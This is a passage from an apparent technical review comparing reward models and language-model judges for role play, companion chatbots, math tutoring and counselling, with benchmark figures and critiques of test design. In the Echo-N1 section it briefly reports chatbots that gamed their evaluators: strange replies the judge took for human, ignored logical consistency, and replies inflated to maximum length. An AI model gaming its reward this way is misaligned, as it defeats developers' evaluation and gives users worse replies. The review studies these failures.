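To create RoleRM's training data, annotators ranked five replies to the same message in each of about 35,000 conversations. They picked the best and worst replies first, and ordered the rest afterwards. Their instructions were to favour replies that moved the story on and showed the character's personality, and to penalise contradictions, forgotten personas and replies of more than about 80 words.

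Ding and colleagues tried three ways of turning a ranking from A (best) to E (worst) into pairs for the Bradley-Terry loss:

- *Adjacent pairs* compare each reply with the next one down, such as A with B and B with C. Five replies give 4 pairs.
- *Best and worst pairs* compare A with every other reply, and E with every other reply. This gives 7 pairs.
- *All pairs* include every possible comparison, which gives 10.

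Adjacent pairs contain the whole ranking in principle, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, but training on them did not converge reliably. Neighbouring replies are often about equally good, so their order is probably the least reliable part of a ranking, and no pair directly shows the model that A is much better than E. The other two methods worked better, but neither was stable. With best and worst pairs, accuracy rose early and then fluctuated. With all pairs, it rose for two passes through the data and fell slightly in the third.

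Cleaning the labels made training steadier and raised accuracy for both methods. Ding and colleagues first removed uncertain samples by majority vote and a second check. Several experts then reviewed these samples and confirmed only the best and worst reply in each group, because even experienced annotators found a full ranking difficult. They discarded the groups they couldn't decide on. Adding the confirmed samples back improved the model again. About 205,000 pairs from the new rankings remained after filtering.

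The final RoleRM's training data also included 50,000 samples from existing role-play collections and about 106,000 general preference pairs, some of them from HelpSteer2. General data made up roughly 30 per cent of the total. Ding and colleagues report that this mixture improved all seven abilities, and conclude that consistent labels matter more than whether the data come from a subjective task. RoleRM is therefore evidence for adding a lot of role-play data to general data, but is less informative about training on role play alone.

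### Would RoleRM's lead survive a different test?

The benchmark somewhat favoured RoleRM. RoleRM's annotators ranked replies by the same seven abilities that the benchmark measures, and the training and test data come from the same four role-play collections, although no item appears in both. CharacterRM also did well on data like its own, but it fell behind GPT-4o on another group's data.

The way Ding and colleagues made the pairs may also have given RoleRM a shortcut. The preferred replies started as lines that people had written for novels, films and television, and the rejected ones were synthetic. DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model, rewrote the human lines so that their style would not reveal their source. This lowered disagreement among annotators from 14.2 to 2.8 per cent, apparently because they had sometimes mistaken a rough human line for the worse reply. But the rewriting kept the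 original writers' ideas. Some of RoleRM's additional training pairs came from collections that originally contained only the authentic dialogue, so the model may have learned to recognise authentic lines even after they were reworded. A test in which language models wrote both replies would show how much this matters.

The benchmark also contains unusually clear cases, because a pair stayed in only if the preferred reply was better on at least one criterion and no worse on any other. In one batch of 1,000 candidate pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 filtered out 287 and people then rejected another 541, leaving 172. Ordinary role play is full of replies that are more vivid but slightly out of character, and RoleRM's accuracy on those could be well below 88 per cent. The general-purpose judges' results are also worse than they appear, since GPT-5 got only about two thirds of the credit on pairs that people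 easily agreed on.

Part of the judges' poor performance may be due to how Ding and colleagues tested them. Each judge compared the two replies twice, once in each order, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. It also rated each reply separately with a whole number from 0 to 9. The reported score is the higher of the two methods' results.

Under the benchmark's basic rule, a judge is right only if it scores the preferred reply higher, so a tie counts as wrong. However, GPT-5's 69.44 per cent on narrative is 37.5 out of 54, so a tie apparently earned half a point. This is fair, because tossing a coin would earn the same on average, but it hides how accurate the judge was when it had a preference. If GPT-5 tied on a fifth of the pairs, it was right on about 74 per cent of the others. It would have had to tie on more than half of the pairs for its accuracy on the others to match RoleRM's.

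The prompts are a bigger concern. They list the seven abilities without defining them, while RoleRM learned from annotators who had a full page of guidelines. The rating prompt also gives the scale inconsistently, first as 1 to 10 and then as 0 to 9. Ding and colleagues note that no established best practice exists for judging role play. Still, the main advantage of a prompted judge is that a developer can give it new instructions, and this test barely used it. RoleRM beat briefly instructed judges from 2025 and earlier, but a judge from late 2026 with the annotators' guidelines in its prompt might do much better.

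### Judges when people agree, and when they don't

Ye and colleagues' benchmark, CharacterArena, compares whole conversations instead of final replies. Two chatbots play the same character in the same scenario with the same simulated user, and a prompted judge picks the better conversation. This avoids a weakness of tests with a fixed history, in which a chatbot has to continue a conversation that another system or author began.

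To check the judge, Ye and colleagues had five people label 200 pairs of conversations. The best of three judges, DeepSeek-R1, was right on 73.9 per cent of the pairs where all five people agreed. All three judges became less accurate as human agreement fell. Subasic and colleagues found the same pattern in everyday conversations, where judges also made errors on items that people had labelled unanimously.

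In a separate experiment, three graduate students compared conversations by different versions of a chatbot. Their agreement was 0.473 on Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. The students preferred the version trained with Ye and colleagues' new method, but by a smaller margin than the judge did in CharacterArena. Ye and colleagues attribute the smaller margin partly to the students' disagreements. Another possible reason is that the chatbot's training rewards also came from a prompted language model, whose preferences may be similar to the judge's.

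In the new method, the judge sees all the candidate replies to a message and scores them together rather than one at a time. Ye and colleagues tested this on 50 conversations with five replies each. It improved the correlation with human scores by 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 21 per cent for GPT-4o and 15 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B. The method lets the judge compare each reply with the others and requires no extra labels. But, as with pairwise choices, a high score may only mean that the other replies were worse, so scores from different groups of replies are hard to compare.

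Newer judges have produced mixed results. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for 200 role-play queries correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. GPT-5.1 was therefore close to a human rater, but below the correlation of about 0.94 (the square root of 0.88) that a perfect evaluator would have with each annotator.

The judge in *PHASE-Tree* (2026) was much further from its ceiling. Three people rated 200 replies, with an alpha of about 0.6. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rater, a perfect evaluator would correlate at about 0.9 with the raters' consensus. The judge correlated at 0.59 on the character score and 0.65 overall. When three different judges scored the same replies, the method rated best at staying in character depended on the judge, but the method with the largest gain on the paper's semantic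 score was the same for all three.

Comparisons of win rates can make agreement look better than it is. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), three people annotated each of 60 samples and generally favoured the same role-play models as the paper's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the paper's win rates count every tie as a win for the first model in the pair. If people and the judge both called many ties, the first model would have a high win rate with both, even if they rarely agreed on which samples it had won. The paper also reports exact agreement on wins, losses and ties, which avoids this problem.

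### When GPT-4 supplies the labels

A developer can have a strong judge label the data and train a smaller evaluator to imitate it, instead of paying people for the labels. *MMRole* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this for characters that talk about pictures. GPT-4 compared each chatbot's reply with a reference reply, wrote a brief assessment, and scored both replies from 1 to 10 on each of eight criteria. The chatbot's final score is its own score divided by the reference's, so 8 against a reference of 10 becomes 0.8.

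Dai and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on about 23,200 of these assessments. They call it a reward model, but it writes an assessment before its scores, so it is closer to a fine-tuned judge. Training raised the share of outputs that contained a score from a third to 100%.

| Comparison | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Trained evaluator with GPT-4 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 with people | 0.73 |
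| Trained evaluator with people | 0.65 |

The trained evaluator learned most of GPT-4's judgments but seems to have lost some accuracy. Its overall correlation with people was 0.65, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4. The loss was largest for fluency, where its correlation was 0.31 and GPT-4's was 0.67. However, the comparison used only 20 pairs of replies, each judged on eight criteria by four people, so the overall difference could be chance. Other chatbots' replies to the same 20 questions also seem to have been in the training data, which would make the test easier.

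GPT-4 wrote both the reference dialogues and the labels. If its labels are biased towards its own way of playing a character, the trained evaluator could learn the same bias, and close agreement with GPT-4 would not reveal this. Imitating GPT-4 makes scoring cheaper but gives the evaluator no independent information about what people like.

### Sounding human

Companion chatbots are supposed to talk like a person even when they aren't playing a known character. For *Echo-N1*, researchers at the company NatureSelect tested whether evaluators could tell if a person or a language model had written a reply. They also trained two evaluators for this task, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the preceding conversation. Both write out their reasoning before giving a label, so they too are fine-tuned judges.

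| Evaluator | Ordinary test set (% right) | Deceptive replies (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 43.7 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.7 | 32.3 |
| Trained, reply only | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| Trained, with conversation | 89.5 | 31.3 |

The general-purpose judges did no better than random guessing would on evenly balanced labels. The deceptive replies came from an earlier experiment in which the researchers used a prompted judge to train a chatbot. The chatbot learned to write strange replies that the judge classified as human. The second test used these replies, so prompted judges were bound to do poorly on them. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 96 replies.

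The labels in both tests record who wrote a reply, not whether anyone liked it. A judge that can't recognise human writing may still predict which of two replies a user would prefer, so these results don't show that general-purpose judges are bad at evaluating companion chatbots overall.

The evaluator that sees only the reply does best in the table, but it also led to the reward hacking described earlier, in which a chatbot learned to ignore logical consistency. The evaluator that saw the conversation missed more than two thirds of the deceptive replies but worked better for training a chatbot. Its own training data included human conversations in which a language model had rewritten the last reply, and others in which the researchers had swapped the user's last message for one from a different conversation. The swaps forced it to take into account whether a reply made sense as an answer.

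The result was different for empathy, where evaluators had to pick the more empathetic of two replies. They got credit only if they picked correctly with the replies shown in both orders, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote training replies of varying quality and graded them, and human annotators checked the results. On similar test data, the researchers' trained 32-billion-parameter evaluator was right 93.3 per cent of the time and Gemini 88.8 per cent. When another model, Kimi K2, wrote the replies, the trained evaluator's accuracy fell to 69.0 per cent, while Gemini's rose to 92.0 per cent.

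The trained evaluator was slightly better than Gemini on familiar replies but much worse on unfamiliar ones, a clear case of distribution shift. Gemini, however, needed a prompt thousands of tokens long, which the researchers had written with psychologists, and its accuracy fell sharply when they shortened it. They considered the long prompt too slow and expensive for the thousands of judgments that training requires.

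They also fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model, on the same empathy data. It was right on 98.0 per cent of the familiar pairs and 78.3 per cent of those with Kimi K2's replies, although its test was easier because it scored each reply separately and so couldn't be affected by their order. When the researchers used its scores to train a chatbot, the chatbot's replies grew longer until they reached the maximum length. The preferred replies in the training data were usually longer, and WorldPM had learned to reward length regardless of content.

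## Tutoring

A good tutor often withholds the answer and offers hints and questions so that the pupil can work it out, which teachers call *scaffolding*. Because a good assistant gives the answer, an evaluator trained on what people like in an assistant could prefer the wrong reply from a tutor, such as one that tells a pupil the sum of two fractions instead of giving a hint.

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models' ability to solve maths problems diverges from their ability to tutor. Qwen2.5-Math, a model built for maths, solved 88 per cent of a set of school word problems. But when it replied to pupils' mistakes, the paper's tutoring evaluator scored its replies above a human teacher's only 6 per cent of the time.

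### From teaching criteria to preference pairs

The evaluator behind that result is a specialised reward model. Macina and colleagues trained it on preference pairs they made from existing annotations, without asking anyone to compare two replies.

The larger source was MRBench, a collection of about 1,600 tutor replies, most of them written by language models. Human annotators had labelled each reply on eight criteria, including whether it locates the mistake, reveals the answer, makes the next step clear and sounds encouraging. Macina and colleagues counted how many criteria each reply met. When two replies to the same pupil had different counts, they marked the one with the higher count as preferred, which produced 4,521 pairs.

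Counting the criteria that a reply meets gives each criterion the same weight, so a friendly tone can make up for giving too much away. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova and Kochmar, 2026) describes a conversation about the name of a five-sided shape. One reply prompts the pupil to recall the prefix for "five", in a neutral tone. The other is more encouraging but partly gives the name away. Both replies get the same total, although Petukhova and Kochmar consider the first better teaching.

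The other source was MathDial, a set of conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils in which each teacher turn is labelled by purpose. It added 3,615 pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply is an early turn in which the teacher probes the pupil's thinking or directs the pupil to part of the problem, and the rejected reply is the written solution.

Macina and colleagues then fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. They call the model's output the Scaffolding score.

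### Experts against novices

The test used Bridge, a collection of real online tutoring conversations in which experts had rewritten novice tutors' replies. An evaluator was right if it scored the expert's version higher than the novice's. The reward model was right on 84 per cent of 482 pairs.

The prompted judges were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Prometheus 2, a small fine-tuned judge. All three scored below 70 per cent. The general reward models were barely above chance, including the Skywork model that scored 64 per cent on role play.

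Macina and colleagues also trained the reward model on different sets of pairs to see which labels mattered.

| Training pairs | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions against solution steps, in artificial dialogues | 22,753 | 60 |
| MathDial | 3,615 | 77 |
| MRBench | 4,521 | 80 |
| MRBench and general preference data | about 16,700 | 80 |
| MRBench and MathDial | 8,136 | 84 |

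The artificial dialogues supplied the most tutoring pairs but were the least useful source. Like the MathDial pairs, they contrast a question with part of a solution, so this contrast alone does not explain MathDial's 77 per cent. The most likely explanation is that MathDial's preferred replies came from real teachers. Adding about 12,000 general preference pairs did not improve accuracy, and neither did adding a margin to the loss, which left accuracy at 79 per cent.

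The last gain, from 80 to 84 per cent, is close to the margin of error for 482 pairs. Macina and colleagues also chose their final model by its accuracy on this test, which probably inflates its score slightly.

One of their examples shows what the model learned. A pupil has to find the cost of mini croissants for 48 sandwiches. She wrongly assumes that each sandwich needs two croissants, and gets $64 instead of $32. A reply that praises her solution scores −5.1, and a human teacher's reply that starts doing the calculation for her scores −1.9. A reply that asks how many croissants each sandwich needs, the point she got wrong, scores 7.7.

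The scores so far are sensible, but another reply, a question about why she multiplied 24 people by 2 sandwiches, scores 7.5 even though that step was correct. The paper wrongly describes this question as aimed at the exact error. In this example at least, the reward model scores questions clearly higher than answers but gives nearly the same score to a question about the mistake as to a question about something else.

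### When both replies are reasonable

The expert-novice test may also be easier than it sounds. Petukhova and Kochmar point out that the novices in Bridge often wrote generic feedback such as "try again". The reward model had also trained on some Bridge replies, because MRBench includes them, though not on the test conversations.

To get a harder test, Petukhova and Kochmar had four people directly compare pairs of replies from MRBench. About three quarters of the pairs had close scores on a weighted version of the criteria count. The annotators had degrees in computing and were not necessarily teachers, but they agreed well, with a kappa of 0.72 overall and 0.62 on close pairs.

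MathTutorBench's reward model was right on 83 per cent of a fresh set of Bridge pairs but only 69 per cent of these human preferences, even though its training data may have included some of the replies. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, tested on most of the same preference pairs, scored between 58 and 66 per cent depending on the model and the prompt. The reward model's lead over general-purpose models was only about 3 points here, which is within the margin of error, compared with more than 14 points on the expert-novice test.

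Petukhova and Kochmar trained a reward model with just half a billion parameters and report a score of 74 per cent. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite replies to make them better or worse in one respect, such as how precisely they located the mistake, and added some of the resulting pairs to the MRBench data. However, 74 per cent is the best result from 17 training mixtures, which averaged 70 per cent, and they seem to have chosen the mixture using the test pairs. The model's advantage over prompted judges is therefore probably smaller than the reported gap of 74 to 66 per cent.

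The human preferences also show why the number of criteria a reply meets is an imperfect label. In one example, a pupil says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. One reply reminds her to multiply before adding, and it meets every criterion. The other says only "Great try! What was your first step?" and loses marks for not locating the mistake. The annotators preferred the second reply because it made the pupil look for the mistake herself.

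### A newer judge with a detailed rubric

In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London gave a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, much fuller instructions. It read each chat up to the current turn and rated the tutor's reply from 1 to 5. A reply gets 1 if it tells the pupil the answer, and 5 if it withholds the answer, addresses her specific error and leaves the thinking to her. The prompt includes worked examples and a warning that a long, polished explanation is not evidence of scaffolding.

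The judge, GPT-5-mini, was tested on 550 pairs of replies from MathTutorBench's data. It scored the preferred reply higher in 516 pairs, gave both replies the same score in 32 and scored the other reply higher in 2, for an accuracy of 93.8 per cent.

That figure is higher than the reward model's 84 per cent, but the two come from different tests. The 550 pairs come from the reward model's training data, and Neagu and colleagues did not run their judge on the expert-novice pairs. They acknowledge that the comparison is not strict.

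The training pairs may also be much easier. Neagu and colleagues describe the 550 pairs as 15 per cent of the dataset, which implies a total of about 3,670, far from the 8,136 used in training but close to the 3,615 from MathDial. If the sample came only from MathDial, the judge just had to prefer a teacher's question to a written solution, using a rubric that gives the lowest marks for revealing the answer. If the sample also included MRBench pairs, the judge still had a rubric that draws on the same criteria that produced the labels. The result shows that GPT-5-mini can apply those criteria reliably, but not that it can recognise an expert's reply better than the reward model can.

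### Students who want the answer

Neagu and colleagues used the judge mainly to find out whether students cooperate with scaffolding. They scored nine datasets, which they count as 9,490 chats, though the figures for the separate datasets add up to 9,098. The judge rated both the tutor's scaffolding and *student uptake*, which runs from +1 when the student follows the tutor's lead to −1 when the student overrides it.

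| Type of chat | Average uptake in each dataset |
|---|---|
| Tutoring benchmarks | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Deployed chatbots designed to scaffold | 0.30, 0.36 and 0.68 |
| Deployed chatbots without scaffolding | −0.07 and −0.02 |

Students using deployed chatbots often ignored a guiding question and either asked for the answer or moved on to something else. In one chat, the tutor kept asking good questions until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it. More scaffolding was weakly correlated with higher uptake in these chatbots, with correlations of about 0.3.

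Neagu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the chat interface, because people don't feel rude ignoring a chatbot. Age may matter too. All five datasets with average uptake above 0.5 involve school-level work, and the four below 0.5 come from universities. One of the school datasets contains real pupils with human tutors and averages 0.76, so simulated pupils alone don't explain the high uptake.

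The uptake scores are also less certain than the scaffolding scores. Two people reviewed 282 chats and agreed with 79 per cent of the judge's ratings, but they could see those ratings before deciding. A high uptake score does not mean that a student is learning, since a student who only replies "I don't know" gets the top score.

A student can reasonably ignore a tutor's question. One who has been stuck for hours may need a direct explanation, and Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators agreed that the tutor should give the solution once hints have failed. MathTutorBench's reward model had little chance to learn this exception. Its MathDial pairs use only the teacher's first three turns, and the solution is always the rejected response. In its MRBench pairs, revealing the answer counts as a fault. Neagu and colleagues' rubric has a similar problem, because it gives a low score even to a tutor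 who repeats a correct answer to confirm it. These exceptions would be much easier to add to the rubric than to the reward model.

### PEARL's reward model

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator that scores complete tutoring dialogues. It reads the problem, the reference solution and a description of the simulated pupil, then rates the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, withholding the answer, adapting to the pupil and emotional support.

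Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 803,000 examples of dialogues that Gemini 3 Pro had scored, with written reasons for the scores. The resulting model is a fine-tuned judge, although they call it a reward model. Only the test used human teachers' judgements. Two teachers independently compared 300 pairs of dialogues and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each evaluator agreed with the teachers. The group sizes are inferred from the published percentages.

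| Evaluator | All 300 pairs | Clear (123) | Medium (102) | Close (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's evaluator | 82.0 | 94.3 | 76.5 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 89.4 | 71.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0 | 89.4 | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 54.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| MathTutorBench's reward model | 50.7 | 50.4 | 54.9 | 45.3 |

Training raised Qwen3-32B's agreement by 27 points. But the trained evaluator beat GPT-5.1 by only 11 pairs out of 300, and by one pair among the close ones, so its lead could easily be chance. Chang and colleagues did not report a result for Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied the labels, so it is unclear whether the trained evaluator improved on Gemini's judgments or only reproduced them in a smaller model.

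The pairs were grouped as close or clear by the gap between the scores that another Gemini model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the two dialogues. An evaluator trained on a related model's scores may well do best on the "clear" pairs, so the results for each group also need some care. The overall figure of 82.0 per cent doesn't depend on this grouping, but without the teachers' level of agreement before their discussion, we can't estimate the highest figure an evaluator could be expected to reach.

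MathTutorBench's reward model performed at chance on complete dialogues because it was trained to score single replies. Like CharacterRM in role play, it did well on data similar to its training data but failed on another group's test.

Chang and colleagues also used their evaluator to train PEARL's tutor, which the evaluator seems to overrate slightly. It scored PEARL's tutor at 92.9 and GPT-5.1 at 91.8, but teachers who compared the two without knowing which was which preferred GPT-5.1 in 52 per cent of cases and PEARL's tutor in 38 per cent.

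### What newer judges still miss

Newer judges do well at answering concrete questions about a dialogue. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), people and judges rated maths tutoring on qualities such as whether the tutor revealed the answer. Four judges had kappas of 0.74 to 0.87 with the human consensus on 100 borderline dialogues, and slightly higher on 100 clear ones. The three human raters had kappas of only 0.51 to 0.55 with each other, though a consensus is less noisy than a single rater.

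Subtler teaching moves are harder for a judge to recognise. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on two of them. The model's F1 score, which is high only if it finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms, was 0.83 for helping a struggling pupil and 0.67 for pushing a pupil to reason more rigorously. People also agreed less about the second move, so part of the difference may come from inconsistent labels.

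Judges can also give credit for a teaching technique that doesn't help the pupil. In a conversation from *EduFair-Bench* (2026), the tutor asks a probing question and then answers it in the same turn. The judge gave credit for the question, while the human annotator noticed that the pupil had nothing left to work out. This is a single example, but it resembles the reward model's high score for a question about the wrong step.

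The most direct recent comparison still favours a specialised evaluator. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) compared how GPT-5, ten human annotators and LoMTL, an evaluator made for this task, ranked tutor replies. LoMTL's average kappa with the annotators was 0.52, and GPT-5's was 0.44. GPT-5 was also one of the tutors, and it usually ranked its own replies above those of a small model trained for tutoring. People who rejected GPT-5's replies most often did so because the replies revealed the final answer. GPT-5's preference for its own replies may therefore explain some of the gap, and a judge that had written none of the replies might have done better.

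### Where the early gap came from

Vague prompts seem to explain only a small part of MathTutorBench's early lead. Macina and colleagues' longer prompt warned against high scores for revealing the full answer, but the judges still stayed below 70 per cent. Petukhova and Kochmar tried a basic prompt, short guidelines, a ranked list of priorities with examples, and a nine-step checklist. The short guidelines worked best, and results across three models and four prompts varied by only 8 points. A detailed rubric may help more with a newer model that can follow it, but none of these experiments tested a strong judge with both a vague prompt and a detailed one.

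The weakness of the judges mattered more. On PEARL's pairs, Qwen3-32B agreed with teachers 55 per cent of the time, Qwen3-235B 73 per cent and GPT-5.1 78 per cent, with none of them trained on tutoring ratings. This 23-point range is larger than the reward model's original lead, and Macina and colleagues used judges older than any of these three.

The choice of test also contributed to the reward model's early lead, since the lead nearly disappeared when people compared replies of similar quality. Most of the early lead therefore probably came from weak judges and a test that suited the reward model. A specialised evaluator may still beat a strong current judge with clear instructions by a few points on conversations like those it was trained on, but the evidence from PEARL is also consistent with no lead.

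## Counselling and emotional support

Counsellors, like tutors, often hold back advice so that clients can work things out for themselves. Because counselling sessions are confidential, researchers have few public transcripts to rate and usually have to construct the data they use to train or test an evaluator. The meaning of a high score depends partly on how they constructed that data.

### A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels

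Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built the preference dataset PsyCoPref from 26,483 messages in which people describe a problem. For each message, four language models from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply as a therapist. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply. Four are basic requirements: empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three, which come from counselling theory, are helping clients explore their own thoughts, supporting their confidence in making decisions, and recognising how ready they are to change.

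GPT-4o, rather than the experts, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles, and Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores. They kept a training pair only if the two averages differed by at least one point, which left 34,329 pairs. The 2,324 test pairs are even easier to tell apart, because each contains the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies to a message. Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry reward models from small versions of Llama 3.

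| Evaluator | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels (%) |
|---|---|
| PsyCoPref reward model, 3 billion parameters | 98.1 |
| PsyCoPref reward model, 8 billion parameters | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as a judge | 88.2 |
| Nemotron 70B, a general reward model | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 80.1 |
| Skywork 27B, a general reward model | 69.2 |
| Skywork 8B, a general reward model | 57.9 |

When Zhang and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama on HelpSteer2, the general preference data described earlier, it scored 81.7 per cent. Adding PsyCoPref to the training data raised the score to 97.5 per cent.

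The comparison with prompted judges is less informative. The judges had to pick the better of two therapists' replies using a prompt that left out the seven principles, so they lacked the standard that GPT-4o had applied. The table also reports agreement with GPT-4o, not with therapists.

To check the labels, Zhang and colleagues had two professional psychotherapists label 200 of the pairs. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, while the two therapists agreed with each other on 174, or 87 per cent. On pairs with a clear gap, the therapists therefore agreed with GPT-4o's labels about as often as they agreed with each other.

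This check does not show that the therapists would agree more with the reward model than with a judge. On average, the labels matched a therapist 88.5 per cent of the time. If those 200 pairs are typical, a reward model that differs from the labels on 2 per cent of pairs would match the therapists on 86 to 91 per cent. Llama 3.1 70B differs from the labels on about 12 per cent, so it could match the therapists on anything from 77 to nearly 100 per cent. The reward model's ten-point lead could shrink or reverse if therapists supplied the labels.

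A later experiment compared GPT-4o's judgements directly with the therapists'. Both chose between GPT-4o's own replies and those of a chatbot that Zhang and colleagues had trained with their reward model. GPT-4o, this time with the principles in its prompt, made the same choice as the therapists in 82.5 per cent of 200 comparisons.

### Original lines against planted faults

PsyCoPref covers only the reply to a client's first message. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests evaluators on whole courses of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which clients learn to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Its 118 cases, each six sessions long, come from textbooks, the website of the American Psychological Association and a synthetic collection called DiaCBT. At each test point, the evaluator reads a summary of the earlier sessions, a summary of the current one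 and the most recent turns, and chooses between possible replies.

The right answer is always the counsellor's original line. Ten language models wrote the alternatives and were told to include a subtle fault from a list of 21 that real therapy clients have complained about. The list includes not listening, judging the client, and leaving them with less hope.

Three licensed CBT practitioners each judged 200 pairs of replies, and chose the original in 86, 92 and 94 per cent of them. At least two chose it in 96 per cent, and all three made the same choice in 84 per cent. It follows that all three preferred the faulty reply in 8 pairs. Most of the labels are sound, but a few are probably wrong.

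PRMB has two tests. In the first, the evaluator picks the better of two replies. In the second, it picks the original line from a set of five. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on the first test and 20 per cent on the second.

| Evaluator | Pairs (%) | Sets of five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 86.5 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | 83.7 | 62.7 |
| Skywork V2 8B reward model | 83.7 | 60.9 |
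| InternLM2-20B reward model | 81.2 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge | 78.0 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b as a judge | 75.0 | 48.6 |

Zhou and colleagues do not describe any of their 16 evaluators as trained on counselling data. PRMB therefore compares general reward models with general-purpose judges and provides no evidence about specialised reward models such as PsyCoPref's.

The reward model at the top of the table was best on pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was best on sets. This can happen because an evaluator succeeds on a set only if it ranks the original line above all four alternatives, so the distribution of its errors matters as well as their number. An evaluator that is right on 86 per cent of pairs, with its errors scattered at random, would succeed on only about 55 per cent of sets (0.86⁴). An evaluator that is right on just 78 per cent of pairs would succeed on 78 per cent of sets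 if it got every pair wrong in some conversations, perhaps because it underrates certain original lines, and every pair right in the rest.

DeepSeek-V3.2's results resemble the second case. If its errors had been scattered, it would have been right on about 37 per cent of the sets, but it was right on 73.4 per cent.

The format may also have helped the judge. A reward model scores each reply separately, whereas Zhou and colleagues asked the judges to choose from the candidates, and the original reply may stand out beside four faulty ones. The two tests also use different conversations, which may explain some of the difference. The set test is closer to the task of a developer choosing the best of several drafts, although real drafts would not all have planted faults.

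### Could an evaluator just recognise the source?

A rule that always picked the text from the original case would get every item right in both PRMB tests, which none of the three practitioners did. Zhou and colleagues removed replies of very unusual length, but differences in wording and rhythm remain. Distinguishing human writing from machine writing would not be enough to apply the rule, because the lines from DiaCBT are also synthetic.

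The evaluators in the table show no sign of relying on such a rule. None scored close to 100 per cent, and Zhou and colleagues did not train any of them on PRMB's pairs. But a reward model trained on pairs made this way could easily learn the rule, and RoleRM's role-play data had a similar weakness. To exclude this possibility, a test would need some original lines with faults added and some good replies written by language models.

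Zhou and colleagues also checked whether PRMB predicts how useful an evaluator is for choosing replies. Each evaluator picked the best of 16 candidates, and a program measured how closely the chosen reply resembled the counsellor's own. The evaluators' ranking on this measure correlated at 0.70 with their ranking on PRMB and at 0.63 with their ranking on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. But an evaluator that merely recognised the style of the source would also do well on this measure.

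There is also sometimes a better reply than the therapist's original one. In *Mind Companion* (2026), experts compared therapists' real replies with GPT-5.2's, without knowing which was which. Across ten pairs, they gave GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 for overall quality and the therapists 3.52. PRMB avoids this problem by instructing its language models to write worse replies, but a reward model that learned to prefer therapists' own words could reject better replies.

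DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o mini were also among the ten models that wrote the faulty replies. If they favour their own writing, PRMB understates how well they judge other models' replies.

Accuracy varied somewhat with the kind of fault. Six of the best evaluators averaged 85.8 per cent on pairs where the therapist misbehaved, for example by judging the client, and 79.4 per cent on pairs where the reply risked a bad effect, such as a loss of motivation. Giving GPT-4o mini relevant CBT material to read raised its accuracy on pairs from 83.7 to 85.8 per cent. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy on sets from 62.7 to 57.8 per cent. Longer reasoning did not reliably help in other kinds of dialogue either.

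### Judges and ordinary raters

People without clinical training can say which of two replies sounds more supportive. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three universities, uses 300 conversations in which one person describes a difficulty and another offers support. People and language models wrote possible next replies, and five human raters compared each pair without a rubric. The language model judges, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, were given a rubric with five qualities: sounding human, acknowledging feelings, noticing details, moving the conversation forward and staying within the supporter's role.

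Across 1,125 comparisons, the judges agreed with people 78.7 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5 per cent of the time. The paper treats these rates as a match, but by the formula given earlier, the agreement ceiling would be about 88 per cent. The paper's methods also compare the judges with the majority of five raters, and another person would probably have matched that majority more than 79.5 per cent of the time.

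The judges agreed with each other 85.9 per cent of the time, more often than they agreed with people, which suggests that they share some preferences that people do not. In ambiguous cases, where the five raters had no clear consensus and the judges' scores were mixed, agreement between judges and people fell to 61.3 per cent. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the labels were less reliable in these cases.

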